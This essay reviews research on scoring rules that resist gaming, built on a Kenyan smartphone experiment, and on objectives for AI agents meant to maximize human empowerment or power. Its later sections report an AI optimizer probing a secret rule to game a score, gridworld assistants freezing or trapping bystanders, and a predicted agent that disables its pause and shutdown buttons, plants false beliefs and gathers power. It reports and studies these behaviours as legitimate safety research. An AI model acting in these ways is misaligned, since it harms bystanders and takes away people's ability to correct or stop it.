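If Togo had chosen aid recipients by their phone records every year, people would eventually have learned which habits brought in money. Lenders that score borrowers by their phone use already have this problem. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster spent months testing 30 SIM cards, worked out a lender's rule and took 30,000 dollars in a day. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, propose accounting for gaming before a rule comes into use, by measuring how easily people can change each behavior it uses. They tested the idea on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

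### How far people shift

Suppose a rule pays people according to several recorded features of their behaviour. For any one feature:

- *n* is the person's natural level, the one they would choose if nothing depended on it.
- *x* is the level they actually show.
- *w* is the feature's weight in the rule, the payment for each extra unit.
- *c* is how costly the feature is to fake.
- *g* is how good this person is at gaming.

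Moving from *n* to *x* gains the person *w*(*x* − *n*) and costs *c*(*x* − *n*)²/2*g*. Small changes are therefore cheap and large ones expensive. The person keeps going until one more unit costs as much as it pays, which happens when *w* = *c*(*x* − *n*)/*g*. The shift is therefore

*x* − *n* = *gw*/*c*.

Doubling the weight doubles the shift and quadruples the money gained from it. If everyone were equally good at gaming, all payments would rise by the same amount, and the agency could cancel the rise by lowering the base payment. Errors arise because people differ in *g*, so payments partly reward skill at gaming.

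An ordinary rule uses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour. The robust method instead looks for the weights that will give the smallest errors after people have changed their behaviour in response to the rule.

### When the better predictor is easier to fake

In an invented example, an agency wants to pay households according to need, using a questionnaire score and an inspector's score for crowding. The two scores are unrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correct payment is a base sum plus 3 dollars for each point on the questionnaire and 2 dollars for each point on the inspector's score. Nobody can fake the inspector's score. For the questionnaire, *c* is 1, and half the households never exaggerate (*g* = 0) while the other half are good at it (*g* = 2).

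With the ordinary weight of 3, the exaggerators raise their scores by 6 points and gain 18 dollars each. If the agency cuts the base payment by 9 dollars to stay within budget, the exaggerators, who are half the households, each get 9 dollars too much, and the honest households each get 9 dollars too little.

For any weight *w* on the questionnaire, the average squared error is

(3 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

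The first term is the error from ignoring real differences in need, and the second is the error from exaggeration. The sum is smallest when *w* is 1. The table gives the typical error, the square root of the average squared error.

| Weight on the questionnaire | Error if nobody exaggerates | Error once households respond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary rule) | $0 | $9.00 |
| 0 (questionnaire dropped) | $3.00 | $3.00 |
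| 1 (robust rule) | $2.00 | $2.24 |

The questionnaire predicts better than the inspector's score but gets half as much weight. Dropping it would be a mistake, because even a gamed answer contains some information.

Companies usually keep the rule secret and refit it periodically. In the example, an agency that refits its rule to last year's answers would find the questionnaire almost useless and cut its weight from 3 to 0.3. Households would then have little reason to exaggerate, so the answers would look informative again and the agency would raise the weight to 2.75. The weight would end up swinging between about 0.4 and 2.6 indefinitely. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, similar swings continued after 1,000 rounds. The ordinary rule's squared error in that simulation was 0.25 on the training data but 4,198 once people responded, compared with 6.86 for the robust rule.

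Refitting would leave only one weight unchanged, about 1.21, and that weight is still too high. This is because refitting treats the current amount of exaggeration as fixed, when a higher weight causes more of it. Frankel and Kartik draw the same distinction in *Improving Information*, and recommend that a designer commit to putting less weight on manipulable data than the data would later seem to justify.

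Gaming also wastes effort. If all the households were equally good at exaggerating (*g* = 1), the ordinary rule would pay everyone correctly after the cut in the base payment, but each household would have spent 4.50 dollars' worth of effort just to keep the same payment. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), lets a policymaker count this wasted effort against a rule. The accuracy results from Kenya don't include it.

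### Paying people to change their phone habits

The participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Each week the app set them a challenge. In control weeks they received a fixed sum whatever they did, which revealed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents at the time) for every incoming call.

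The researchers assigned the offers at random, so they could attribute the average difference from control weeks to the money. The table converts their cost estimates into the predicted response to an offer of one shilling per unit.

| Behaviour | Predicted weekly change |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | +29 |
| Texts received | +27 |
| Calls made | +2.1 |
| Calls received | +0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | +0.5 |
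| Average length of calls, in seconds | almost none |

People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9 per cent easier. Other differences, which the survey questions didn't explain, were larger. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they were, for example, high earners. The correct payment was proportional to the income they had reported at the start, up to that maximum. The researchers randomly assigned the ordinary or the robust rule, and either kept it secret or disclosed it. Participants who were shown the rule got the formula in plain words and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. Each rule used at most three features.

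The ordinary rule for income paid 0.63 shillings per call made and 0.07 per text received, and deducted 0.40 per text sent. The robust rule still paid 0.54 per call made, but deducted only 0.11 per text sent. It also dropped texts received and deducted 0.12 per evening text, a count that is somewhat harder to fake.

### The price of transparency

The table shows the typical error in payments, averaged over all the traits the researchers tested.

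| | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When the rules were secret, the small difference between them could have been chance. People tried to game the rules by guessing what they rewarded, but 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction. Once the rules were disclosed, 75 per cent went in the direction the rule rewarded, and the robust rule's error was 11 per cent smaller than the ordinary rule's.

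An agency loses accuracy when it publishes its decision rule. Publishing the ordinary rule raised the error by 23 per cent, while publishing the robust rule instead raised it by only 9.3 per cent. This helps any public body that has to explain its decisions, because it now has a defence against gaming other than secrecy.

These percentages probably overstate what a typical programme would gain. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the researchers chose traits partly because the two rules differed for them, which favours traits where gaming matters. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was 5 per cent and could easily have been due to chance. Phone use also predicted some traits very poorly. It explained less than 3 per cent of variation in income, so even without gaming, the rule's typical error was only about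 1 per cent smaller than if everyone had received the same sum.

The increase in error from disclosing a rule is also less certain than the robust rule's advantage. The appendix reports separate results for participants whom the app had never paid for any of the behaviours in the rule they faced. In this group the robust rule still did 12 per cent better when both rules were public, but disclosure didn't increase the errors. The ordinary rule's error was 5.12 dollars when secret and 4.68 when disclosed. The 5.12 figure is imprecise, but perhaps people needed practice before disclosure helped them much.

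Limiting an ordinary rule to behaviours that are hard to fake may work nearly as well as using the robust rule, though it still requires finding out which behaviours those are. The researchers simulated such a rule for income, using only the half of behaviours that were hardest to fake. Its predicted error when disclosed was 3.60 dollars, against 3.59 for the robust rule and 3.88 for an unrestricted ordinary one. For intelligence, none of the methods made much difference.

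### Costs that change

Measuring the costs took months of weekly payments. The researchers also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess the costs. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. For the seven behaviours in the rules for income and intelligence, measured costs differed by a factor of about 100, while the guesses differed by a factor of 1.5. Even so, a rule for income built on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the full method's predicted improvement. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that rough cost estimates may be enough if they keep the rule from relying on features that are very easy to fake.

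That fits another of their results. The model was better at finding robust rules than at predicting how badly the ordinary rules would do once disclosed. It predicted an error of 7.78 dollars for the disclosed ordinary rules, far above the actual 4.64, though its prediction for the robust rules was close.

Measurements of how hard each behavior is to fake can also go out of date. If a phone company started giving away unlimited texts, texting would immediately become easier to fake. The participants faced each challenge for only a week, whereas people who depended on a payment for years would have time to find easier methods and teach them to each other. The model covers only the people the rule scores, not officials who can alter the data directly, as World Bank staff did with *Doing Business*.

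The effect of gaming also depends on who finds it easy. If the people a programme wants to reach have more free time and so respond more strongly, their response helps to identify them, and the robust method puts more weight on it. If the people in greatest need are the least able to respond, gaming lowers their ranking. The Kenyan finding on technical skills suggests that this second case is more likely for phone-based aid.

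### Faking and real improvement

The model assumes that changing a feature never changes what the feature is meant to indicate. This was reasonable in Nairobi, since a week of extra calls was unlikely to raise anyone's income, but it is much less reasonable for capability measures. The 2020 version notes that the model leaves out a student who "games" a test by studying and therefore knows more. Podimata's survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, separates causal features, which change the real outcome when people change them, from proxies, which don't.

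Suppose the earlier example used hours of reading practice instead of the questionnaire score, and the agency wanted to pay pupils for how well they read. Each hour of practice adds 3 dollars' worth of reading skill. Extra practice therefore raises both the payment and the skill, so the ordinary weight of 3 stays accurate however much pupils respond. The robust method would treat the response as faking and cut the weight to 1. Payments would become less accurate, and the pupils who respond would add 2 hours of practice instead of 6.

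The mistake is worst for the improvements that are easiest to make. If a school index includes whether short-sighted children have glasses, a small reward might persuade many families to get them. A designer who considered only how strongly families responded would reduce the weight on glasses, even though they are one of the cheapest ways to expand what a child can do.

One solution is to use only causal features. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) points out that this can make people's responses productive but may make predictions less accurate. That loss of accuracy seems worth accepting in an optimization target, which has to influence behaviour as well as describe it. To find out which features are causal, researchers could pay a random group to change a feature and then measure the outcome separately, for example by testing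 the pupils' reading. The Kenyan experiment didn't do this, because it compared every payment with a trait recorded at the start.

### An optimizer with cheaper methods

Suppose an AI assistant lets the exaggerating households fake their answers at a tenth of the measured cost, while the agency keeps its robust weight of 1. Those households now raise their scores by 20 points instead of 2. The typical error rises from $2.24 to $10.20, which is larger than the ordinary rule's error before the assistant existed. The correct weight would now be about 0.24, and even with that weight the questionnaire would hardly be worth using. The 2020 paper simulated a much smaller mistake, in which all the costs were overestimated by a factor of two and the links between behaviours were ignored, and the squared error became more than five times as large.

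An AI system that is trying to raise a score is a harder case. Lowering the base payment doesn't change what it does, because it can still gain by changing whatever is easiest to change. Keeping the rule secret is also weak protection, since the system could test it thousands of times, much as the fraudster tested a rule by hand with 30 SIM cards.

The Kenyan cost estimates would also mislead anyone designing a target for such a system. Participants barely changed the average length of their calls, so the model rates it as almost impossible to fake. But one of the people who guessed at the costs said that, if the pay per second was high enough, they would call a friend and leave the line open all day. Once an optimizer found this method, faking long calls would cost it very little. The researchers also set the links between different behaviours to zero, because they couldn't estimate them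 precisely, and adjusted uncertain costs upwards to reduce noise. Both choices are sensible with human participants, but an AI system could search for the combinations and easy methods that they leave out.

The basic procedure is still to try faking each component before using it, give less weight to those that are easy to change without real benefit, and settle the weights in advance. If the optimizer is an AI, the testers should include AI systems at least as capable, working in a simulation where they can do no harm. The easiest method they find would still give only an upper limit on how hard a component is to fake, because a better optimizer might find an easier one. That limit matters less for a component such as glasses for short-sighted children, provided someone checks that the children can see better with them.

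## AI agents told to maximize what people can achieve

Anyone designing a payment rule has to allow for people changing their behaviour to earn more. An AI agent told to raise people's capabilities likewise changes the world to earn a higher score, and it may find methods its designers never tried. Researchers have proposed two main objectives for such agents, one based on how much influence a person has over the future and the other on how many goals the person could reach.

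### Influence measured in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues defined empowerment as the channel capacity between someone's actions and later states of the world. In engineering, channel capacity is the most information a communication line can carry. Here the line runs from the action *A* to the later state *S*:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of MI(*A*; *S*)

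MI stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing *S* reduces uncertainty about *A*. If a panel has eight buttons and each lights a different lamp, the person using it has log2 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If all eight buttons light the same lamp, she has none. Unreliable controls also reduce empowerment. If each of two buttons lights its own lamp 90 per cent of the time and the other button's lamp the rest of the time, she has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

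An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment doesn't need to know what she wants. Calculating empowerment exactly is usually too slow, so researchers have trained assistants on approximations. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) measured how varied a person's final states would be if she acted at random, and Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a model to approximate the influence of her actions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to fill in text that a language model can predict with high confidence, which leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

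Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) accept in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that assistants like Du's and Myers's can help people without a model of their goals. But *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that influence can be useless, using an example that we illustrate here with rooms and lamps. A person wants to get into one of four rooms and has three moves. An assistant can either unlock the doors or connect a board of seven lamp switches, but not both.

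- With the board, she can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each move. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- With the doors, she can enter one of four rooms at one of three moves, or stay outside. That gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

An assistant maximizing empowerment would connect the lamps and leave her locked out of every room. Adding switches or moves can widen the gap without limit.

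Empowerment also doesn't measure whether controls do what people expect. If someone randomly remaps a keyboard, each key still produces a different letter, so empowerment is unchanged, but a person typing as before will produce nonsense.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Earlier tests mostly involved an assistant and one simulated person. Yang and colleagues added a bystander, whom the assistant is not told to help. They generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid. The simulated user and bystander each walk towards their own goal square. When one of them arrives, that person scores a point and gets a new goal elsewhere.

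The researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach the current goal. They measured the bystander's empowerment by how much one move affected the bystander's position three steps later, averaged over an episode. An assistant "disempowers" the bystander if this average is lower than it would be with an assistant acting at random. The table shows how often that happened in 100 layouts per row.

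| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ by more than chance would explain only in the last two rows. The choice of objective mattered more when the assistant had greater abilities, but a more able assistant did not always do more harm. Any fall in empowerment counts, however small, so the percentages show how often bystanders lost influence but not how much.

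The researchers also examined the layouts where bystanders lost most, and found four ways in which it happened:

- An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode.
- One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it.
- One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goals never appeared there.
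- One that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's path. The other assistant gained less from freezing the bystander because its empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random. If that is right, the low figure of 27 per cent reflects a modelling assumption rather than any concern for bystanders.

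They also prove that a bystander loses influence overall if the assistant often enough takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, and if gains elsewhere are too small to compensate. This follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses, but it shows that the assistant can reduce a bystander's influence without a hostile aim.

The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Users reached their goals less often and bystanders more often. The joint objective also requires a weight for each person and information about what every bystander can do, which would be hard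 to get in a crowded street.

These experiments use small grids and simulated people who never adapt to the assistant, so we can infer little from the percentages about homes or offices. But the results show that leaving someone out of an objective can harm that person in the same way that leaving out an attribute does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

### From influence to attainable goals

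Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have designed an objective that covers a whole population and measures goals instead of influence. Their *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) sets out an early version, inspired partly by Sen. Their *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) simplifies it and derives much of it from explicit axioms. The account below uses the 2026 version.

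A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Lucía has finished secondary school. The agent considers a wide range of goals people might have, without trying to learn which ones they actually have, and uses a model of what each person would do to pursue each one. Persuading Lucía to like school would therefore not raise her score by itself, although it did in the latent-variable model.

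The first equation gives *C*, the person's capability to attain one goal.

- If the goal is already attained, *C* = 1.
- If it isn't and nothing more can happen, *C* = 0.
- Otherwise, *C* = *γ* × the average *C* in the next state, where *γ* is a discount slightly below 1.

*C* is thus the chance of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. With *γ* at 0.9, a goal the person is certain to reach in two steps has a *C* of 0.81. The axioms behind this step require, among other things, that *C* depend only on the probabilities of what happens and be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. Other formulas also satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

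The second equation combines the goals into individual power, *I*:

*I* = log2 (Σ *C*^*ζ*)

The sum runs over all the person's possible goals. Five main requirements lead to this form.

- Neutrality: it doesn't matter which goals are attainable, only how attainable they are.
- Unreachable goals: adding one changes nothing.
- Reliability: moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. This forces *ζ* above 1.
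- Delay: discounting every goal equally leaves the ranking of situations unchanged.
- Additivity: power over two unconnected parts of life is the sum of the power over each, which is why the formula has a logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham argue for *ζ* = 2. Suppose one person can choose between two goals and be certain of attaining either. Counting only these goals, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, and *I* is 1 bit. Another person can choose between two coin tosses, each with a different pair of goals as its outcomes, so each of the four goals can be attained with a chance of one half. The sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and *I* is 0 bits. If *ζ* were 1, both people would have 1 bit.

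When every goal is either certain or impossible, *I* is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. It therefore gives the same ranking of people as counting their options, the rule in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem.

This objective handles the locked rooms correctly. If the four rooms are the possible goals, unlocking the doors gives the person 2 bits, while the lamp board doesn't let them reach any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment with individual power in 1,000 randomly generated environments that contained nothing like the lamp board. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two measures can produce different rankings even in environments like these.

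### Adding up people, time and risk

The third equation combines individuals into *P*, the population's present power:

*P* = −log2 (Σ 2^(−*ξ* × *I*))

This sum runs over people, and *ξ* sets how strongly the formula favours those with the least power. With *ξ* = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and *P* is 0. If one has 3 bits and the other has none, the sum is 1/8 + 1 = 1.125, and *P* is −0.17. The equal pair scores higher, although the unequal pair has more bits in total. Even if the more powerful person had a million bits, *P* would still be below zero.

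The axioms treat all people alike and require that *P* rise when power is transferred from a stronger person to a weaker one and stay the same when someone with unlimited power is added. Heitzig and Potham prove that if *k* is no larger than 2^*ξ* − 1, no gain to *k* people who have 1 bit each can make up for another person losing their only bit. With *ξ* = 1, that protects the person against the gains of only one other. If three people have 1 bit each, reducing one to zero and raising the other two to 3 bits raises *P* from −0.58 to −0.32. Protecting someone against the gains of a thousand others requires a *ξ* of about 10, and against the gains of everyone else on Earth, about 33.

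Suppose an agent has £100 to divide between Asha and Bram, every £10 gives Asha 1 bit of power and Bram half a bit, and *ξ* is 1. The agent would give Asha £40 and Bram £60, leaving Asha with 4 bits and Bram with 3. With only £10, it would give everything to Asha. If *ξ* were 10, it would give Bram £6 of that £10, so the priority for disadvantaged people depends on *ξ*, which someone has to choose.

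The fourth equation adds up present power over time and averages over what might happen, to give long-term power, *L*:

*L* = −log2 E[(Σ *δ*^*t* × 2^(−*η* × *P*(*t*)))^*ρ*]

Here E is the average over possible futures, *t* counts periods from now, and *δ* is the agent's own discount. A larger *η* favours steady power over time, and a larger *ρ* favours certainty. With *η* and *ρ* both at 1 and no discounting, two periods at 1 bit each score 0, while one period at 2 bits followed by one at 0 bits scores −0.32. The axioms for this step allow three types of formula. Heitzig and Potham picked the one that penalizes unevenness and risk because they wanted the agent to reduce both.

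If the population or the number of periods can change, deaths and even human extinction can raise the scores. Each person adds a positive term to the sum in *P*, which lowers the score. One person with 1 bit gives a *P* of 1, and a second person with 1 bit brings it down to 0. If a designer recalculated the sum for whoever is alive, every birth would lower the score and every death would raise it. Each further period lowers *L* in the same way, so human extinction would raise *L* if the world model treated it as the end of the sequence. The formulas assume a fixed population. To avoid these effects, the model has to keep dead people in the sum with no power and go on counting periods after their deaths. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in large settings but don't work through this one.

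### Soft maximization

The fifth equation tells the agent how to act. Instead of always taking the action that leads to the highest score, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to

2^(*β* × *Q*),

where *Q* is the long-term power expected after that action and *β* sets how strongly the agent maximizes. This is soft maximization. If one action scores 1 bit above another, the agent is twice as likely to take it when *β* is 1 and 32 times as likely when *β* is 5. With an infinite *β*, it always takes the best.

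Heitzig and Potham include this step because their measures will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, which full maximization could drive to harmful levels. Soft maximization helps when the scores are close. But if a flaw in the model makes a harmful action look 20 bits better than the alternatives, the agent is about a million times as likely to choose it as any one of them, even with *β* at 1.

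A low *β*, however, makes an agent more likely to take bad actions. An agent with *β* at 1, choosing between a good action and one that is 3 bits worse, takes the worse action one time in nine. If there are a hundred such bad actions, it takes the good one only 7 per cent of the time. Choosing a sensible *β* therefore requires knowing how large the errors are and how many bad actions are available.

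### How such an agent would behave

Heitzig and Potham proved some consequences in toy models and inferred others informally. They leave tests in realistic environments to later work, so the table lists expectations about an agent that nobody has yet shown to work among real people.

| Expected behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Offers many options, but not an unlimited number | proof for one person making one choice |
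| Asks for confirmation before carrying out an order | proof for one error-prone person and two possible orders |
| Commits in advance to how it will respond | proof for one perfectly rational person and an agent that fully maximizes |
| Usually allows people to pause it, but prevents its own destruction | approximate formulas and a numerical example |
| Follows social norms and divides resources fairly | informal argument |
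| Withholds tools that people would probably use to harm themselves | informal argument |
| Sometimes gives people false beliefs about one another | informal argument |
| May gain more power for itself than for people | informal argument |

Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and the discount per step is 0.99. Her capability to get what she wants is 0.89 if the agent obeys at once and 0.96 if it first asks her to confirm. Asking again would lower it slightly. This is reassuring, because an agent maximizing her capability in this example would check her order once without asking repeatedly.

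When *ζ* is 2, the ideal number of options is about e^*b* − 1, where *b* measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. If *b* is 3, the agent would offer her 19 options, and she would pick the one she wanted only 53 per cent of the time. With two options she would get it right 95 per cent of the time, but the formula scores that menu at 0.9 bits, compared with 2.4 for the menu of 19. Whenever *ζ* is 2, people choose correctly from the ideal menu only a little over half the time, unless they are so error-prone that the ideal menu is very short. That error rate might be acceptable when people are choosing films, but not when they are choosing medicines.

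The most worrying prediction is that the agent may disable the buttons that pause or destroy it. In one numerical example, its help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100. The agent leaves its pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. It disables the button that would destroy it unless she is very unlikely to use it. The more useful the agent has made itself, the more power people lose while it is off, and the stronger its reason to stay on. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume that it might break down or become corrupted, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it. But an agent that disables its pause button takes away people's chance to correct its objective, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires.

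False beliefs could raise people's measured power when they would coordinate badly if they knew the truth. For example, several villages might each contribute to a shared well only if they wrongly believed that the others had already paid. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. By that definition, the agent would be disempowering the villagers while its score rose. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for differences between what people believe about one another and what the agent's own model predicts. The penalty would have to outweigh the benefit of the well.

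### Where the measurement problems go

In theory, this objective does better than most of the measures discussed so far. It counts options people don't take, so someone who is fasting would score higher than someone who is starving. It also accounts for possible future losses. For example, selling a family's goats would lower the score this year if the agent's model predicted that the family would need them in a drought.

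The difficulty is now in making the agent's model accurate. To score the girls in Alta and Baja, the agent has to predict what each girl would achieve if she tried to attend secondary school. It can't work this out from attendance records, for the reasons given earlier. If its model wrongly attributed low attendance to a lack of interest, the agent would credit girls in Alta with an option they don't have and would find no need for a school.

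Errors of this kind may be systematic. Heitzig and Potham warn that the training of the world model, its level of detail and the choice of goals could all lead to convenient inaccuracies and "wishful thinking". The agent's actions also affect the data its models learn from. If it steered people towards tasks they found easy, its model of human behaviour might come to overestimate how well they would do at other tasks. The agent's estimate of their power would then rise even though they could do nothing new.

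Another weak point, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge, is that the set of goals can be badly specified or manipulated, for instance by dividing some goals into many more variants than others. If the set lists every colour of bus separately, painting buses raises individual power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, say that a robot maximizing this kind of objective could game the choice of goals. They don't claim that any of the measures they compare is safe to maximize on its own.

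One proposed fix removes that choice by making every possible state of the world a goal. This works most neatly when each state records the whole history that led to it. But then all 512 histories of the lamp board become goals, and for a person who makes no mistakes, the board again scores higher than the unlocked doors. A neutral set of goals is harder to manipulate, but it again counts the trivial influence that goals were meant to exclude.

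This approach can still omit capabilities, even though it doesn't rely on a list of them, because a goal can refer only to things the world model represents. If the model has no variable for privacy, no goal concerns it, and an agent could install cameras in every home without lowering its score. In the basic version, a goal is also a condition at a single moment, so it is hard to express "never being watched". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the definition to whole sequences of events, but someone still has to make sure the model records who is watching.

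Goals that exclude each other cause the same problem here as in the ICECAP questionnaires. If the set of goals includes a demanding career and a close family life but not the combination of the two, someone who must choose between them scores 1 bit, the same as someone who can have both. Adding the combination as a third goal fixes this case, but a real life has a great many such combinations.

### Trivial and vital goals

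The neutrality axiom treats all goals alike. Suppose a man is certain of attaining any of eight goals, one of which is visiting his dying mother. An agent that prevents the visit but gives him two new television channels raises his power from 3 bits to 3.17. Harmful goals also count. Ratti and Graves point out that becoming able to work as a hitman doesn't help a person flourish, yet it would increase that person's power by this measure.

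Heitzig and Potham's partial answer is that important losses tend to affect many goals at once. People who lose their health also become less able to work, travel or look after their children, and a hitman's victims can achieve almost nothing. The agent would therefore usually protect health and safety without anyone telling it that they matter. The answer is weaker for things that matter in themselves but do little to help people achieve other goals. Missing the visit, for example, may not reduce the man's chances of getting anything else he might want.

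The preference for reliability makes this worse. Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of recovering from an illness and an 80 per cent chance of getting a table at a popular restaurant. An action that changes these to 10 and 90 per cent raises the sum of squares from 0.68 to 0.82. The objective favours people who have less, but among one person's goals it favours those the person is already likely to achieve. The effect on the patient's later goals might make the action score worse overall, but the agent will take this into account only if its model predicts that effect correctly.

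London and Heidari (2023) argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* that a benefit is meaningful only if it improves basic capabilities, such as those on Nussbaum's list, or helps a person carry out a life plan that fits their own considered values. Adding an option isn't enough. A smart speaker that lets someone play music without picking up a phone adds one, but they call this a weak benefit because for many people it is a minor convenience that doesn't advance their lives.

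Their account, which extends Sen's notation, sets two conditions that any acceptable action by an AI system must meet.

1. A person who had at least one available life above the minimum on every basic capability must still have one afterwards.
2. For each of the best lives a person could have led, by their own values, something at least as good must remain.

A life counts among the best if no other available life is at least as good in every respect and better in some. London and Heidari value lives on several dimensions and deliberately avoid adding these into one number. If Jill finds engineering better paid and teaching more rewarding, both can be among her best lives. An agent must not take away teaching just because engineering remains, but it may remove a job that is worse than both in every respect. The first condition is weak on its own because it would allow an agent to cut her options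 to a single acceptable life.

The two approaches also treat protection differently. London and Heidari call it unjustified paternalism when a relative installs a monitoring system to keep an older person safe, though she values privacy more. In their view, overriding someone is acceptable only if one knows what she would choose with full information, she lacks some relevant fact, there is no way to tell her in time, and the burden on her is proportionate. Pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train meets these conditions. Heitzig and Potham's agent has no beliefs about what anyone values, so it couldn't check the first condition. It would install the monitor if doing so protected enough of her future power.

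Heitzig and Potham reply that London and Heidari's approach requires a deep understanding of what things mean to people and a hard-to-compile list of fundamental capabilities. They add that people's goals change and can't be reliably identified from behaviour, so an agent that acts on its guesses may serve goals nobody has. London and Heidari partly concede that their approach is hard to put into practice. They don't intend anyone to automate their conditions, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems for anyone who tries. London and Heidari also treat a person's values as fixed, which leaves Jill unprotected if she later wants a career that the agent has removed from her options.

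In terms of Foster's lists of possible preferences, London and Heidari use a short list of the values a person holds now, while Heitzig and Potham use a long list of nearly everything she might want. The short list fails if the agent misjudges her values or they change, and the long list fails if most of what she might want is trivial.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the agent starts out ignorant of people's goals, learns which are more likely, and gives those more weight. The patient's recovery could then count for more than the restaurant table. But likely goals aren't always important, and learned weights bring back the problem with Lucía's score. If the agent learns that Jill tends to want what she has been talked into wanting, it can raise her measured power by talking her into goals that are easy to reach.

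London and Heidari's conditions seem more useful as limits on such an agent than as its objective. People could set a few minimums in advance, such as being able to see a doctor or refuse a monitor, and forbid the agent to trade them for anything else. Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure as a limit, by allowing only actions that aren't expected to reduce long-term human power below its present level. This limit removes the reward for endlessly adding lamps, but the agent could still use extra lamps to make up for a locked door. A separate minimum for each important capability would prevent that trade, provided someone other than the agent checks whether people can actually open the doors.
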